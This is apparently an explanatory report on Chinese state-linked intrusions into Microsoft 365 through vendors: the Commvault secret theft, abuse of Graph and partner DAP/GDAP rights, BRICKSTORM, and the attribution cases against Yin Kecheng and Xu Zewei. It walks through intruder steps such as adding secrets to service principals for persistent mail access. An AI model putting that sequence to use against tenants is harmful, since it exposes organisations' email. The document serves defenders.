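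After taking control of an application, the intruders copied data through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to read and change information in Microsoft 365. A program with a valid token can use Graph to retrieve messages from a mailbox or files from OneDrive (personal storage) and SharePoint (shared storage). Silk Typhoon took data from all three. If an application had permission to use Exchange Web Services, another interface to mailboxes, the intruders also took mail through it. Since May 2026, Microsoft (2026) has seen heavy use of Graph and downloads from the same storage services in intrusions it has not tied to Silk Typhoon.

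A backup program makes the same requests to Microsoft Graph every night. Microsoft's guidance on application secrets warns that an exposed secret lets attackers blend in with legitimate operations. Mail requested through Graph goes directly from Microsoft's data centre to whoever holds the token, without passing through the customer's firewall.

### The Commvault breach

Commvault sells backup software that customers can run themselves, and a SaaS version, also known as Metallic, that it hosts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Metallic can back up Microsoft 365, which requires the kind of access that Nightcopy has.

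Customers could set up this access by approving an application that Commvault managed, as the dental practice did with Nightcopy, or by registering an application in their own tenant, creating a secret for it and entering the secret in Commvault's console. Commvault's *Recommended Security Practices for Azure Apps Configuration* advised customers to use the second method, change the secret regularly and limit the network addresses that could use it. Each secret then works in only one tenant, but Commvault has to store a copy of every one, so an intruder who reaches the store may still be able to enter many customers' tenants.

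On 20 February 2025, Microsoft warned Commvault of unauthorised activity in its Azure environment. Commvault called in outside investigators and law enforcement, and found that the intruder had exploited a zero-day. Four days after the warning, it issued an advisory for a flaw in its web server software, later designated CVE-2025-3928, that let an attacker create and run web shells. SecurityWeek's *Companies Warned of Commvault Vulnerability Exploitation* gives the flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10.

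According to Commvault's *CV_2025_03_1* (2025), an attacker can exploit the flaw only with valid login details for the Commvault software. The intruder must therefore have obtained a login first, and Commvault's notices do not explain how. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, also gives outsiders little detail, listing the flaw as "unspecified". The entry appeared on 25 April, two months after the first fix, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities three days later.

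Commvault disclosed the possible theft of customers' secrets gradually. In its first public notice, on 7 March, it said only that it had changed the affected credentials. On 27 April, it reported new threat intelligence and said it was working with the FBI and CISA. On 4 May, more than ten weeks after Microsoft's warning, it said the intruder may have accessed some of the credentials that certain customers used for their Microsoft 365 environments. Commvault was replacing the credentials it managed, and it asked customers with their own applications to replace theirs. Installing the update would not have been enough for these customers, because a copied secret still works after the flaw is fixed.

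The delay may have been less serious than it looks, since Commvault says it promptly contacted the customers it knew were affected. But other customers had little reason before May to suspect that their own secrets had been compromised. Commvault says in its annual report that Microsoft notified it of unauthorised activity in both February and April. It has not said whether the second notice meant that the intruder had come back or that Microsoft had found more evidence of the original intrusion.

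#### How many customers, and what did they lose?

Commvault has never published an exact number of affected customers. In March it described them as a handful, and in April as a small number of customers it shared with Microsoft. The April description adds little, because anyone who backs up Microsoft 365 is a Microsoft customer.

These figures also cover only the customers Commvault knew were affected, and the intruder may have held secrets for others. If the intruder took secrets that customers had created for their own applications, each would have opened one tenant. If the intruder took the secret of an application that Commvault managed for many customers, the small number of affected customers would reflect which tenants the intruder chose to enter, or which entries investigators could detect. Commvault's wording fits customers' own applications slightly better, but it also replaced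 the credentials it managed, so it evidently could not rule out the second, more serious possibility.

Commvault has repeatedly said that the intruder did not access the backup data it stores for customers. In its alert of 22 May, CISA said that the intruder may have accessed the stored secrets, and that this had provided unauthorised access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. These statements can both be true, because Commvault was referring to the copies in its own storage, while the secrets gave access to customers' live mail and files at Microsoft. A customer who read only Commvault's assurance could easily have concluded that its email was safe. Neither organisation has said what, if anything, the intruder took.

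#### A larger campaign?

CISA suspected a larger campaign against SaaS companies' cloud applications with "default configurations and elevated permissions". In the Nightcopy example, these would be applications that customers had approved with the provider's suggested settings, including broad access that nobody later reduced.

The statement is tentative, and CISA named no other company and gave no evidence. It declined to explain why it issued the alert then. A Commvault spokesperson said the alert contained nothing new since the company's 4 May notice, according to The Record's *Commvault clients should beware of campaign targeting cloud applications, CISA says*. That may well be true of Commvault, but its notice did not mention a suspected larger campaign.

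Some coverage confused the suspected campaign with the Commvault flaw. SecurityWeek's summary described a widespread campaign targeting the flaw, but CISA was concerned about applications at several SaaS companies, most of which presumably did not use Commvault's web server. In CrowdStrike's cases in August, a group had entered at least two SaaS providers and gone on to their customers. This gives CISA's suspicion some support, though less if Commvault was one of the two.

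#### What Commvault changed

Commvault has since removed the secret from the standard set-up. According to its *Adopting Best Security Configuration for Providing Access to Azure AD Tenant*, the applications it hosts for many customers now use federated credentials. The platform running a program issues a short-lived token that identifies the program, and Entra ID accepts the token in place of a secret. An intruder who controlled the program's server could probably still obtain tokens, but could not steal a password that works from anywhere for months. Galway (2026), the company's deputy security chief, argues in *Security Best Practices* that it is best to have no static credential at all. Commvault now recommends these shared applications, although it earlier advised customers to create their own.

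### Who links Commvault to Silk Typhoon?

Neither Commvault nor CISA has publicly named Silk Typhoon as the intruder. Microsoft, which discovered the activity, did not respond when The Record asked which country was behind it.

The public link comes from CrowdStrike's report of 21 August 2025. CyberScoop and The Hacker News, covering the report, included CVE-2025-3928 among the flaws Murky Panda had exploited, and CyberScoop explicitly cited CrowdStrike. By July 2026, CrowdStrike's text no longer mentioned CVE-2025-3928, and the only flaw it identified by number was the Citrix flaw CVE-2023-3519.

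The change followed CrowdStrike's quick retraction of the claim. Help Net Security corrected its article and added a note about the retraction less than two days after the report came out. Uncorrected copies of the other two articles still circulate, so a reader can easily find the claim without seeing the retraction.

The note does not include CrowdStrike's reason for the retraction. The company may have learned that the claim was false, in which case someone other than Silk Typhoon probably broke into Commvault, if the intruder there used this flaw. Or it may have found only that it could not support the claim, which would leave the question as open as it was before the report. The retraction removes the most direct evidence for the link but is not evidence against it.

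Help Net Security kept another suggestion in its article, that CrowdStrike's unnamed SaaS provider seems to fit Commvault. This is the outlet's own comparison, and CrowdStrike has not confirmed it. The two accounts do have a good deal in common:

| | CrowdStrike's unnamed provider | Commvault |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A zero-day | A zero-day that also required a valid login |
| Credential | The provider's application secret, almost certainly | Some application secrets, possibly |
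| What it opened | Customers' tenants, where the group read email | Customers' Microsoft 365 environments |
| Date | Not published | Microsoft's first warning came on 20 February 2025 |
| Intruder | Murky Panda | A suspected nation-state actor |

In its advice to customers, CrowdStrike also uses a backup application as its example of a program whose unusual behaviour is suspicious. This could hint at the provider's business, or it could just be a convenient example.

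Microsoft's own account also suggests a link between Silk Typhoon and the Commvault breach. Two weeks after warning Commvault about an apparent state-backed intruder in Commvault's systems, Microsoft listed cloud data management companies among those whose stolen keys Silk Typhoon was using. Commvault is such a company, so Microsoft may have been referring to it. But there are many other companies in the field, and Microsoft had been following the campaign since late 2024, so it could equally have meant earlier victims.

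Other groups also know this method, so its use alone does not identify the intruder. The intruders in the SolarWinds campaign, which the United States attributed to Russian intelligence, added credentials to victims' applications in 2020 and used them to collect email. Secureworks later published a demonstration of the version that reaches a provider's customers, so any capable espionage group could have read how it worked by 2025.

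For now, Commvault should not count as a known victim of Silk Typhoon. The group is a plausible suspect, and probably a better one than any other group named in public, but the evidence is a resemblance between two descriptions and the timing of Microsoft's report. The one company known to have made a direct claim withdrew it.

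## How does a service provider's administrator account reach its customers?

In the other kind of break-in CrowdStrike described, the group took over a user account at a company that administers Microsoft services for other businesses. The account had administrator rights in the customers' tenants. The group used those rights to enter one customer's tenant, then set up ways to reach the customer's email that did not depend on the account.

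### What a cloud solution provider does

A cloud solution provider is a company in Microsoft's partner programme that sells Microsoft's cloud services to other businesses and supports them. The managed service provider that looks after the dental practice could well be one. If so, it would sell the practice its Microsoft 365 licences, bill it for them and take its support calls.

A provider needs very little access to sell licences. According to Microsoft's FAQ for partners, a provider without administrative rights can place and manage orders, but cannot see a customer's users, assign licences to them or open support tickets for them. If the practice hired a receptionist, the provider could sell it another licence but could not assign the licence to her. A practice with no IT department pays the provider to do such jobs, so it has good reason to grant administrator rights. It also has a reason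 not to revoke them, because Microsoft warns that a provider that loses them can no longer ask Microsoft for help on the customer's behalf.

### Delegated administrative privileges

For years, providers got these rights through delegated administrative privileges (DAP). The arrangement relies on two groups of users in the provider's own tenant, Helpdesk Agents and Admin Agents. When a customer grants DAP, each group receives a role in the customer's tenant:

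- Helpdesk Agents become Helpdesk Administrators, who can reset the passwords of ordinary users and of other Helpdesk Administrators.
- Admin Agents become Global Administrators, who hold the most powerful role in Entra ID and can change almost anything in the tenant.

The provider's staff do not need an account at each customer. They sign in with their own work accounts, and Entra ID gives them the role assigned to their group. If a provider has sixty clients and all of them have granted it DAP, a technician added to the provider's Admin Agents group becomes a Global Administrator at all sixty. No client has to approve her, and an intruder who takes over her account gets the same rights. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that once Silk Typhoon has compromised a provider, it can access any tenant that has granted the provider access.

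A customer may not realise how many outsiders have this power. An administrator would normally check who holds which role in the Entra admin centre, but Microsoft says these partners do not appear there. To see which companies have delegated rights, the customer has to open the separate Partner relationships page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

Cancelling DAP may not remove all of the provider's access either. If the provider set up an Azure subscription for the customer, through which the customer rents servers and storage from Microsoft, the provider's Admin Agents group automatically became an owner of the subscription. The group remains an owner until the customer removes that role separately.

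### From one account to a customer's email

In CrowdStrike's case, the provider had DAP rights in its customers' tenants, and the intruders had compromised a user in its Admin Agents group. They went on as follows:

1. They used the compromised account, which made them Global Administrators in the tenant of every customer that had granted DAP.
2. They created a new user in one customer's tenant. This gave them an account there that would keep working if the provider locked them out of the first one.
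3. They added the new user to several groups that already existed in the tenant. One of these groups made it an Application Administrator, a role that can manage all of a tenant's application registrations and service principals.
4. They used that role to add their own secrets to existing service principals, the identities that represent programs in a tenant. They could then sign in as those programs.
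5. Some of the programs had permission to read email, so the intruders now had it too.
6. At least one of the programs had permission to add secrets to other applications. This gave the intruders a second way back in.

An Application Administrator does not automatically have access to anyone's mailbox, but can gain it by adding a secret to a program that already has access, such as Nightcopy's backup program in the earlier example.

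A Global Administrator can add secrets without creating a new user, and CrowdStrike does not explain why the attackers created one. One likely reason is that an account inside the customer's own tenant attracts less attention than a provider's account doing unusual work. Adding the user to an existing group may also have been less conspicuous than giving it a powerful role directly.

Deleting the new user would not have shut the intruders out. Entra ID attaches a secret to the service principal rather than to the user who added it, so the secret still works after that user is deleted. The intruders could also have kept signing in as the programs if the customer had cancelled DAP and the provider had reset the compromised account's password. CrowdStrike says the group created the user "temporarily", which suggests that the intruders deleted it themselves when they had finished with it.

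To shut the intruders out, the customer would have had to find all the added secrets, along with anything the intruders had created with them, and remove everything at about the same time. If the customer had deleted only the secret that gave access to email, the intruders could have signed in as the program with permission to add secrets and created a new one.

CrowdStrike describes this sequence at one unnamed provider. It does not say when the intrusion happened, how the group compromised the first account or how much email the group read. The account could reach every customer that had granted DAP, but CrowdStrike describes what the group did in only one customer's tenant, so the number of tenants the group entered is unknown.

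Few comparable cases are public. Sebastian Walla, a CrowdStrike analyst, presented a solution-provider case and a SaaS case at a conference in June 2025. Walla wrote in the abstract of the talk, *When Your Partner Betrays You* (2025), that there was little public reporting on such attacks against Entra ID, apart from those by Cozy Bear, CrowdStrike's name for a Russian espionage group. According to a third-party summary of the talk, Walla counted at least three trusted-relationship compromises in the cloud since 2024. CrowdStrike's August report also describes three, two at SaaS providers and one at the solution provider, so these are probably the same cases. If they are, the solution provider was compromised in 2024 or the first half of 2025, after Microsoft had supposedly replaced most DAP relationships with a safer arrangement.

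### What GDAP changes

The replacement for DAP is granular delegated administrative privileges (GDAP). Microsoft's *GDAP Migration FAQ for customers* says the company is retiring DAP because access that is both long-lasting and highly privileged is susceptible to attack. It cites attacks on DAP by Nobelium, Microsoft's name at the time for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign.

| | DAP | GDAP |
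|---|---|---|
| Scope | Global Administrator for all Admin Agents and Helpdesk Administrator for all Helpdesk Agents | Only the roles in the provider's request, which the provider assigns to chosen groups of its staff |
| Duration | Until the provider or the customer cancels it | Between 1 and 730 days, with optional automatic extensions of six months |
| Customer's approval | Came with a new customer relationship, or followed when an existing business accepted an invitation | The customer accepts a request that lists the roles and the duration |

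The time limit does not always end a provider's access, because the provider can turn on automatic extension for an existing relationship without asking the customer again. The relationship then continues until someone ends it or turns the extension off. Microsoft does not allow automatic extension for relationships that include the Global Administrator role, so a provider that wants to keep that role has to ask the customer again at least every two years.

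GDAP also lets a provider divide its customers among its staff. Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* presents this as one of the main differences from DAP. The dental practice's provider could split its technicians into three groups with twenty clients each, so an intruder who took over one technician's account would reach twenty tenants instead of sixty. But Microsoft's FAQ also allows the provider to put all its staff in one group that manages every customer, which is simpler to run but leaves every client exposed if a single account is stolen.

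How much GDAP would have helped in CrowdStrike's case depends on which roles the provider had. The default set for new customers does not include Global Administrator, but it does include three other powerful roles:

- User Administrator, which can manage users and groups
- Privileged Role Administrator, which controls who holds which role
- Privileged Authentication Administrator, which can reset the sign-in methods of any user, including other administrators

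Someone with the first two roles could probably create a user and make it an Application Administrator, as the intruders CrowdStrike described did in their second and third steps. Some types of provider also get the Application Administrator role by default. A provider has to assign the default roles to groups of its staff before anyone can use them, so it can limit the dangerous ones to a few people. If the provider requests only the Helpdesk Administrator role, an intruder could still reset an employee's password and perhaps read that employee's mail, but could not add secrets to programs.

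### How much DAP is left?

Microsoft took longer than planned to stop creating DAP relationships. It originally meant to stop on 17 January 2023, according to CRN's *Deadlines Loom For Microsoft Security Partners’ Granular Delegated Administrator Privileges Transition*. That May, it moved the date for new customers to 25 September, according to *New timelines*, a post by Microsoft community manager JillArmour (2023). But the September change applied only to test accounts. Microsoft extended it to real customers in stages from 10 October to 2 December 2023.

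A provider could have thousands of existing DAP relationships, and on 22 May 2023 Microsoft began converting them to GDAP itself. If a provider had not set up GDAP, Microsoft created a one-year GDAP relationship and removed DAP 30 days later. If the provider had already set it up, Microsoft planned to remove the old DAP relationship that July.

This conversion did not narrow the access much. Microsoft automatically gave the Admin Agents group all the roles in the new relationship, including the three powerful ones listed above. A technician who had been a Global Administrator at sixty clients could therefore still decide who held which role at all sixty. Microsoft also suppressed the emails that would normally have told customers about the change, and activated the relationships without the customer approval that is meant to be one of GDAP's advantages.

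Some DAP relationships may have escaped the conversion. Microsoft excluded cases where a GDAP relationship was awaiting approval, had expired or had been ended, although some of these could qualify later. Microsoft still says in its partner FAQ that DAP and GDAP "coexist during the transition period" and that GDAP will eventually replace DAP. This wording may be old, but Microsoft has since updated other parts of the page, including a list of roles it made available in December 2024. In early 2026, First Distribution, a distributor of Microsoft products, headed one of its notices to partners "GDAP Access Required for Microsoft CSP Operations" (*Microsoft Program Announcements*, 2026).

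Providers have not been able to get DAP with new customers since the end of 2023, and Microsoft has removed many of the older relationships. It is unclear whether any remain, and Microsoft has not said how many. If CrowdStrike's case is dated correctly, at least one provider still had working DAP rights in 2024 or 2025.

An old DAP relationship can be dangerous even if the provider now uses GDAP with the same customer. GDAP overrides DAP only for staff who have a GDAP role for that customer. According to Microsoft's FAQ, other members of Admin Agents keep their DAP access. If a provider set up GDAP for the two technicians who look after the dental practice but forgot to cancel DAP, everyone else in Admin Agents would still be a Global Administrator there.

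### Multifactor authentication for providers

Microsoft's partner agreement requires multifactor authentication for every user account at a provider, with no exemptions. Microsoft says partners who do not comply can lose the ability to manage customers' tenants. For a long time, though, providers' employees could still sign in to some Microsoft systems with only a password.

Microsoft has been closing this gap since 2025, starting with Partner Center, the website where providers manage their customers. Microsoft (2025) says every page of the site required multifactor authentication from 30 August 2025, but a September notice from Microsoft (2025) says the rollout started on 8 September.

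Providers also write programs that connect to Partner Center, for example to create accounts or manage orders. Many of these programs act on behalf of a signed-in employee. Microsoft had said that from 1 April 2026 it would block their requests unless the employee had passed multifactor authentication. In a notice of 4 May, Microsoft (2026) still described full enforcement as upcoming. According to First Distribution, Microsoft said on 8 June that enforcement was progressive, "via incremental traffic exposure", which presumably means that it was checking a growing share of requests. In a quarterly briefing, Microsoft likewise told partners that it was blocking such requests but was still extending enforcement in phases. By mid-2026, then, the requirement covered the website and partly covered the programs. None of these notices gives a completion date.

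Besides Partner Center, a provider's employee can reach a customer's tenant through the administration websites for individual Microsoft services. Many of these sites require a sign-in to the customer's tenant, where, according to Microsoft, Entra ID asks for a second proof of identity if a policy requires it. A few sites, including the one for managing Exchange mailboxes, check only that the employee has signed in to the provider's own tenant, so the customer relies on the provider's settings. Microsoft is separately making multifactor authentication compulsory for everyone who signs in to the Microsoft 365 admin centre, which should protect one of the most important of these sites.

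It is unclear whether any of this would have stopped the intrusion CrowdStrike investigated. CrowdStrike does not say whether the compromised account had multifactor authentication, which might well have kept the group out if it had only the password. Once the group had added secrets to the customer's programs, multifactor authentication no longer mattered, because programs sign in without it.

### From the provider's office network to the cloud

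CrowdStrike does not say how the intruders took over the Admin Agent's account. They may have guessed or stolen a password, or come through the provider's office network, since CrowdStrike says the group frequently moves from such networks into cloud accounts. One possible route is the server that synchronises the office network with the cloud accounts, because Microsoft found the group targeting such servers.

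Many organisations have one list of users in Active Directory, for office computers and shared files, and another in Entra ID, for email and other cloud services. A program called Entra Connect, formerly AADConnect, synchronises the lists, so that an employee who changes her office password can use the new one for her email too.

The server running Entra Connect needs privileged access to both systems to do this. An intruder who controls it may be able to use that access to read account information from Active Directory or change accounts in Entra ID. The alerts that Microsoft recommends watching include those for password resets by Entra Connect's own account and for suspicious changes that Entra Connect makes to sensitive users.

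Microsoft says only that compromising these servers "could" let Silk Typhoon gain more privileges and move between the office network and the cloud. It does not describe a case in which the group entered a tenant this way. In some intrusions, the passwords the group stole elsewhere on the office network may have been enough.

An intruder who follows this route into a law firm gets the firm's email. A managed service provider is much more valuable because its accounts can also give access to its clients. An intruder might enter the dental practice's provider through an unpatched firewall, take control of its Entra Connect server and use that to take over a technician's cloud account. If the technician belongs to Admin Agents and the provider's sixty clients have granted DAP, the intruder becomes a Global Administrator at all of them without breaching a client's firewall or stealing a client's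 password.

Microsoft and CrowdStrike have each reported parts of this route, but no published case contains all of it. The provider could also interrupt it, for example by giving technicians separate administrator accounts that exist only in Entra ID, so that Entra Connect never synchronises them. Multifactor authentication would also hinder an intruder who had only a password.

An intruder could also reach a customer's tenant through the provider's remote-management software. Suppose the town council runs its own Entra Connect server and pays the provider to maintain it. An intruder in the provider's console could run commands on that server with administrator rights and might then get into the council's tenant, even if the council had never granted the provider DAP or GDAP.

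## Who carried out these intrusions, and how firm is the attribution?

Microsoft and CrowdStrike attribute the vendor intrusions to a group that they identify by the traces it leaves. American officials have also named people, but have published little of the evidence connecting those people to the traces. The claim that Silk Typhoon broke into the Treasury therefore combines a judgement about which intrusions belong together with a judgement about who carried them out, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

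### How a group gets its name

Suppose a security company investigates break-ins at the dental practice, the law firm and the town council. At the practice and the law firm, it finds the same unusual malicious program sending stolen files to the same rented server. It finds neither at the council, but the intruder there read officials' mail through a backup program, as the intruder at the law firm did. The investigators will put the practice and the law firm in one cluster, a set of intrusions that they believe one team carried out. Two competent companies could disagree about whether the council belongs in it too.

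A program that only one team has is about the best evidence investigators can get. The Justice Department alleges that the web shells Xu Zewei and others left on hacked Exchange servers were specific to Hafnium "at the time". That qualification matters because anyone who finds a web shell can copy it. Yin Kecheng, whom the United States sanctioned over the Treasury breach, allegedly used PlugX, which is weaker evidence because many Chinese groups have shared it for years.

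Servers and internet addresses can help identify intruders who reuse them, but careful intruders avoid doing so. Google's report *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a long espionage campaign in which investigators never saw the same control address at two victims. The intruders also hid behind commercial privacy services and, apparently, a network of hacked home and small-office routers.

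The remaining evidence is behaviour, such as which organisations the intruders pick, how they move around networks and when they work. The intruders in Google's investigation mostly worked between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China, but also in Singapore and Western Australia. Many groups now use the same methods to steal email, so Google's investigators pointed readers to a guide they had written about a Russian group for help finding this group's thefts.

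Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Google's Mandiant see different victims. Microsoft can watch sign-ins to its cloud, CrowdStrike sees computers that run its software, and Mandiant sees the organisations that hire it. They also name clusters of activity differently. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese groups and CrowdStrike uses "Panda". Google first labels a cluster "UNC", for "uncategorised", followed by a number, and may add a proper name when it is more confident in its assessment. When CrowdStrike reports activity that matches Silk Typhoon's, its evidence overlaps heavily with Microsoft's, but some intrusions may appear in only one of the two sets.

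### From the Treasury breach to Yin Kecheng

In its letter to Congress, the Treasury blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group without naming it. The department could examine its own workstations and had the FBI's help, so it was in a good position to judge, but outsiders cannot check how it reached its conclusion.

The name Silk Typhoon reached the public through the press. CPO Magazine used it in covering the breach, and by March 2025 the Washington research institute FDD (2025) had stated as fact that the group entered the Treasury's networks through a contractor. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers who targeted key US infrastructure charged by Justice Department* credits Microsoft with the identification, but Microsoft's report of 5 March mentions neither BeyondTrust nor the Treasury.

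Microsoft's report does not link Silk Typhoon to the BeyondTrust theft, so it does not confirm that the group was responsible. The methods it describes closely match the theft, and the timing fits. Microsoft may well have had BeyondTrust in mind, but it would have been describing other vendors too.

On 17 January 2025 the Treasury Department named Yin as a suspect in the compromise. It described him as a hacker with more than ten years' experience, affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), one of China's intelligence services. It said he was both "involved with" and "associated with" the compromise, which could cover anything from giving the commands to renting the servers. The department did not mention Silk Typhoon. In the same announcement it sanctioned a company over Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telephone networks, so someone who read only the headline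 could mistakenly place Yin in that group.

The sanctions block any property Yin has in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with him. The Treasury, which was also the victim here, did not have to prove its case in court to impose them.

Firmer evidence came on 5 March, when prosecutors unsealed indictments of Yin and Zhou Shuai, a Shanghai data broker who had employed him. The Justice Department listed the Treasury among the victims of the hackers it charged that day. According to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*, prosecutors said that the intruders had worked from virtual private servers leased through an account that Yin and his co-conspirators had set up and controlled. The group had also used that account and linked ones to lease servers for other attacks. The FBI got a warrant and seized them.

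The evidence links the Treasury's computers to rented servers, the servers to an account, and the account to Yin. Prosecutors have not publicly explained how they linked the account to him. A payment in his name would be strong evidence, while a nickname he had used elsewhere would be weaker. Even if Yin controlled the account, that would not prove he carried out the intrusion himself. Zhou allegedly sold access to hacked networks, so one of Zhou's customers could conceivably have used the same servers, though the simpler explanation is that Yin or people close to him did it.

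Officials refused to give reporters more detail because the investigation was still open. The server evidence became public with a seizure warrant, which requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than the one for a conviction. Yin and Zhou, each the subject of a reward of up to $2 million, remained at large in China, so a trial that would test the evidence looks unlikely.

The Record also dates the Treasury breach from about September to December 2024, whereas CRN put its start at 2 December. If The Record is right, the intruders were active for roughly two or three months before the company noticed them.

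### Is Silk Typhoon one group?

The sanctions and the servers point to Yin. The official link between Yin and Silk Typhoon is a list of names for one hacking group. The Justice Department said that Yin and Zhou belong to APT27, a Chinese group that security companies have tracked for more than a decade, and gave eight other names for it, including Silk Typhoon and UNC5221, which Google now calls Armory Castle. (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a capable intruder that stays in its victims' systems.)

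American officials have not described the relationship between APT27 and Silk Typhoon consistently. In a court filing reported in The Hacker News' *U.S. Charges 12 Chinese Nationals in State-Backed Hacking Operations* (2025), the FBI said only that APT27 overlaps with Silk Typhoon and UNC5221. The Record, citing the indictments, describes Silk Typhoon as a subgroup of APT27. Saying that two groups overlap is a much weaker claim than saying they are the same, since they overlap if one person has worked for both. CrowdStrike calls APT27 Emissary Panda and uses two other names for Silk Typhoon and UNC5221.

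Yoder and colleagues acknowledge that others use UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as synonyms, but wrote in September 2025 that Google "does not currently consider the two clusters to be the same". This was six months after the indictments. Mandiant, which Google owns, had assisted the investigation behind them, as had Microsoft, so Google already knew the subject. Google also coined the name UNC5221 and knows best which intrusions it covers. Its view on whether the two names are equivalent therefore deserves more weight than a list of aliases in a press release, even though it published no reasons.

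Prosecutors and security companies may both be describing the facts correctly, because prosecutors group activity by the people they charge, while companies group it by the traces it leaves. If Yin had taken part in operations that Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon and in others that Google calls UNC5221, prosecutors would link both names to one defendant, while the companies would still see two sets of tools and habits. Google's statement leaves open whether Yin took part in the Treasury breach.

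#### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

The disagreement matters because UNC5221 targets some of the same kinds of company as Silk Typhoon, in similar ways. From March 2025, Mandiant responded to intrusions at law firms, SaaS providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies in the United States. The intruders had installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that let them return. Google attributes the activity to UNC5221 and closely related groups that it suspects of links to China.

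The BRICKSTORM backdoor runs on firewalls, other appliances and VMware vCenter servers, most of which cannot run the security software used to monitor ordinary computers. It can also relay traffic, so an intruder in another country can open a company's internal websites as if from inside its office.

The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average. Many victims had deleted the relevant logs by then, and Mandiant often could not establish how the break-in began. In at least one case the intruders used a zero-day.

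Several of their methods would be familiar to Silk Typhoon's victims:

- At one organisation they repeatedly signed in to a server running Delinea Secret Server, a privileged access management product. The traces they left were consistent with a tool that extracts and decrypts every password stored there.
- To read email, they used applications in Entra ID that had permission to open any mailbox in the organisation. Some of the mailboxes belonged to developers and system administrators, others to people whose work touched on Chinese economic or espionage interests.
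- In at least two cases they copied whole virtual servers, including ones that held the organisation's passwords. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside did not run. In a log that Google published, the intruders deleted one copy 28 minutes after they had begun to make it.

They also monitored the people investigating them. After one victim began investigating, they installed a version of BRICKSTORM set to remain dormant until a date months later.

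Google's investigators suggest two possible uses for the SaaS and technology companies besides ordinary espionage. The group could use the companies' data to find new zero-days and their access to reach downstream customers.

If UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon are the same group, the intruders who reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust also spent long periods inside other SaaS providers and targeted BeyondTrust's software again in August 2026. The vendor cases described so far would be a small part of what the group has done. If they are separate, at least two Chinese groups see vendors as a way to reach customers, and stopping one group would not stop the other.

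The main danger for a company checking its own systems is searching only for traces published under the name "Silk Typhoon". The company might examine its cloud accounts, find nothing, and never check the appliances where BRICKSTORM hides.

### Hackers for hire

Some of the confusion over names may come from how China's security agencies buy hacking, if American officials describe it correctly. In *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks*, a public notice issued on the day of the March 2025 indictments, the FBI accuses the MSS and the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, of giving hacking jobs to companies that advertise legitimate security services. Justice Department officials told reporters that this lets Beijing deny involvement. The hackers sometimes received a target, but often they broke in wherever they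 expected to find something to sell.

Zhou's business is an example of the second kind. He founded Shanghai Heiying Information Technology in 2010 and still owns most of it, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*. Since at least 2018 he has allegedly sold stolen data and access to hacked networks, with Yin supplying some of the data. Their victims included technology companies, a communications provider, a university's health system and a local government. In early 2021 Zhou brokered the sale of documents from an American defence contractor cleared for secret work.

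In 2020, however, Zhou seemed to be looking for specific data to sell, based on a list of requirements that included border crossings, telecommunications data and information about public servants. The Treasury thinks the list almost certainly came from Chinese intelligence.

Zhou sold some of Yin's data through i-Soon, a security company whose main customers were government agencies. According to The Record, prosecutors say i-Soon's hackers tried to sell stolen information to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox they got into. Only some of Yin and Zhou's own customers had connections to the Chinese government or military.

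Prosecutors say Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, a company that hacked for the government, and took instructions from officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, which belongs to the MSS. They allege that on 19 February 2020 he told an officer he had got into the network of a university in Texas. Three days later, they say, the officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular researchers working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had their contents.

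A year later, according to the Justice Department, Xu reported his latest successes to an officer, who sent him to a second officer for a list of other successful intrusions. If so, the bureau was probably collecting results from more than one team. Teams working for the same officers may well share tools and targets, and the mixed traces they leave could lead one security company to group their activity into a single cluster and another to divide it into two.

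"State-sponsored" can therefore describe a break-in that an intelligence officer ordered or one that freelancers carried out hoping for a sale. American officials have not said which kind the Treasury breach was. The intruders' apparent interest in sanctions and investment reviews fits a government customer, but freelancers who knew what the government pays for would have chosen the same offices. In March 2025 the Treasury described Yin as a former employee of Shanghai Heiying, and officials have not said who, if anyone, employed him at the time of the breach.

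### The case against Xu Zewei

Xu is the only alleged member of the group known to have appeared in a U.S. court. A grand jury indicted him and Zhang Yu, who is still at large, in November 2023. Prosecutors made the indictment public after Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025, when he arrived in Milan from China, according to *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas).

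The nine counts include wire fraud, damaging protected computers and aggravated identity theft. The alleged intrusions fall into two groups, the thefts of COVID-19 research in 2020 and the Exchange attacks that began late that year. Xu and the others allegedly searched the mailboxes of one Exchange victim, an international law firm, for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". The maximum sentences listed by the Justice Department add up to 97 years, although The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US* gives the total as 77.

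Xu denies the US accusations and calls his arrest a case of mistaken identity. His lawyer told Reuters (2025) that Xu said at a hearing in Milan that he had no motive and suggested that somebody might have hacked into his account and used it. At the time he was an IT manager at a Shanghai company.

That defence points to a weakness in many attributions. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to an account, but they must then show who was using it. The alleged reports to intelligence officers run from February 2020 to February 2021. If they all came from one account, an impostor would have had to use it for a year without Xu noticing, which is hard to believe. But prosecutors have not yet had to show a jury where the messages came from.

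Xu fought extradition for more than nine months before Italy handed him over on 25 April 2026. He pleaded not guilty in Houston two days later. Cluley reported that week that Xu was in the city's federal detention centre. According to the Justice Department, the court had set a detention hearing for 30 April. Neither the outcome of that hearing nor a trial date has come to light.

A conviction is far from certain. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) reports that the United States has extradited and convicted only one Chinese intelligence officer on hacking charges. It adds that prosecutors in economic espionage cases often struggle to prove a defendant's direct ties to Beijing.

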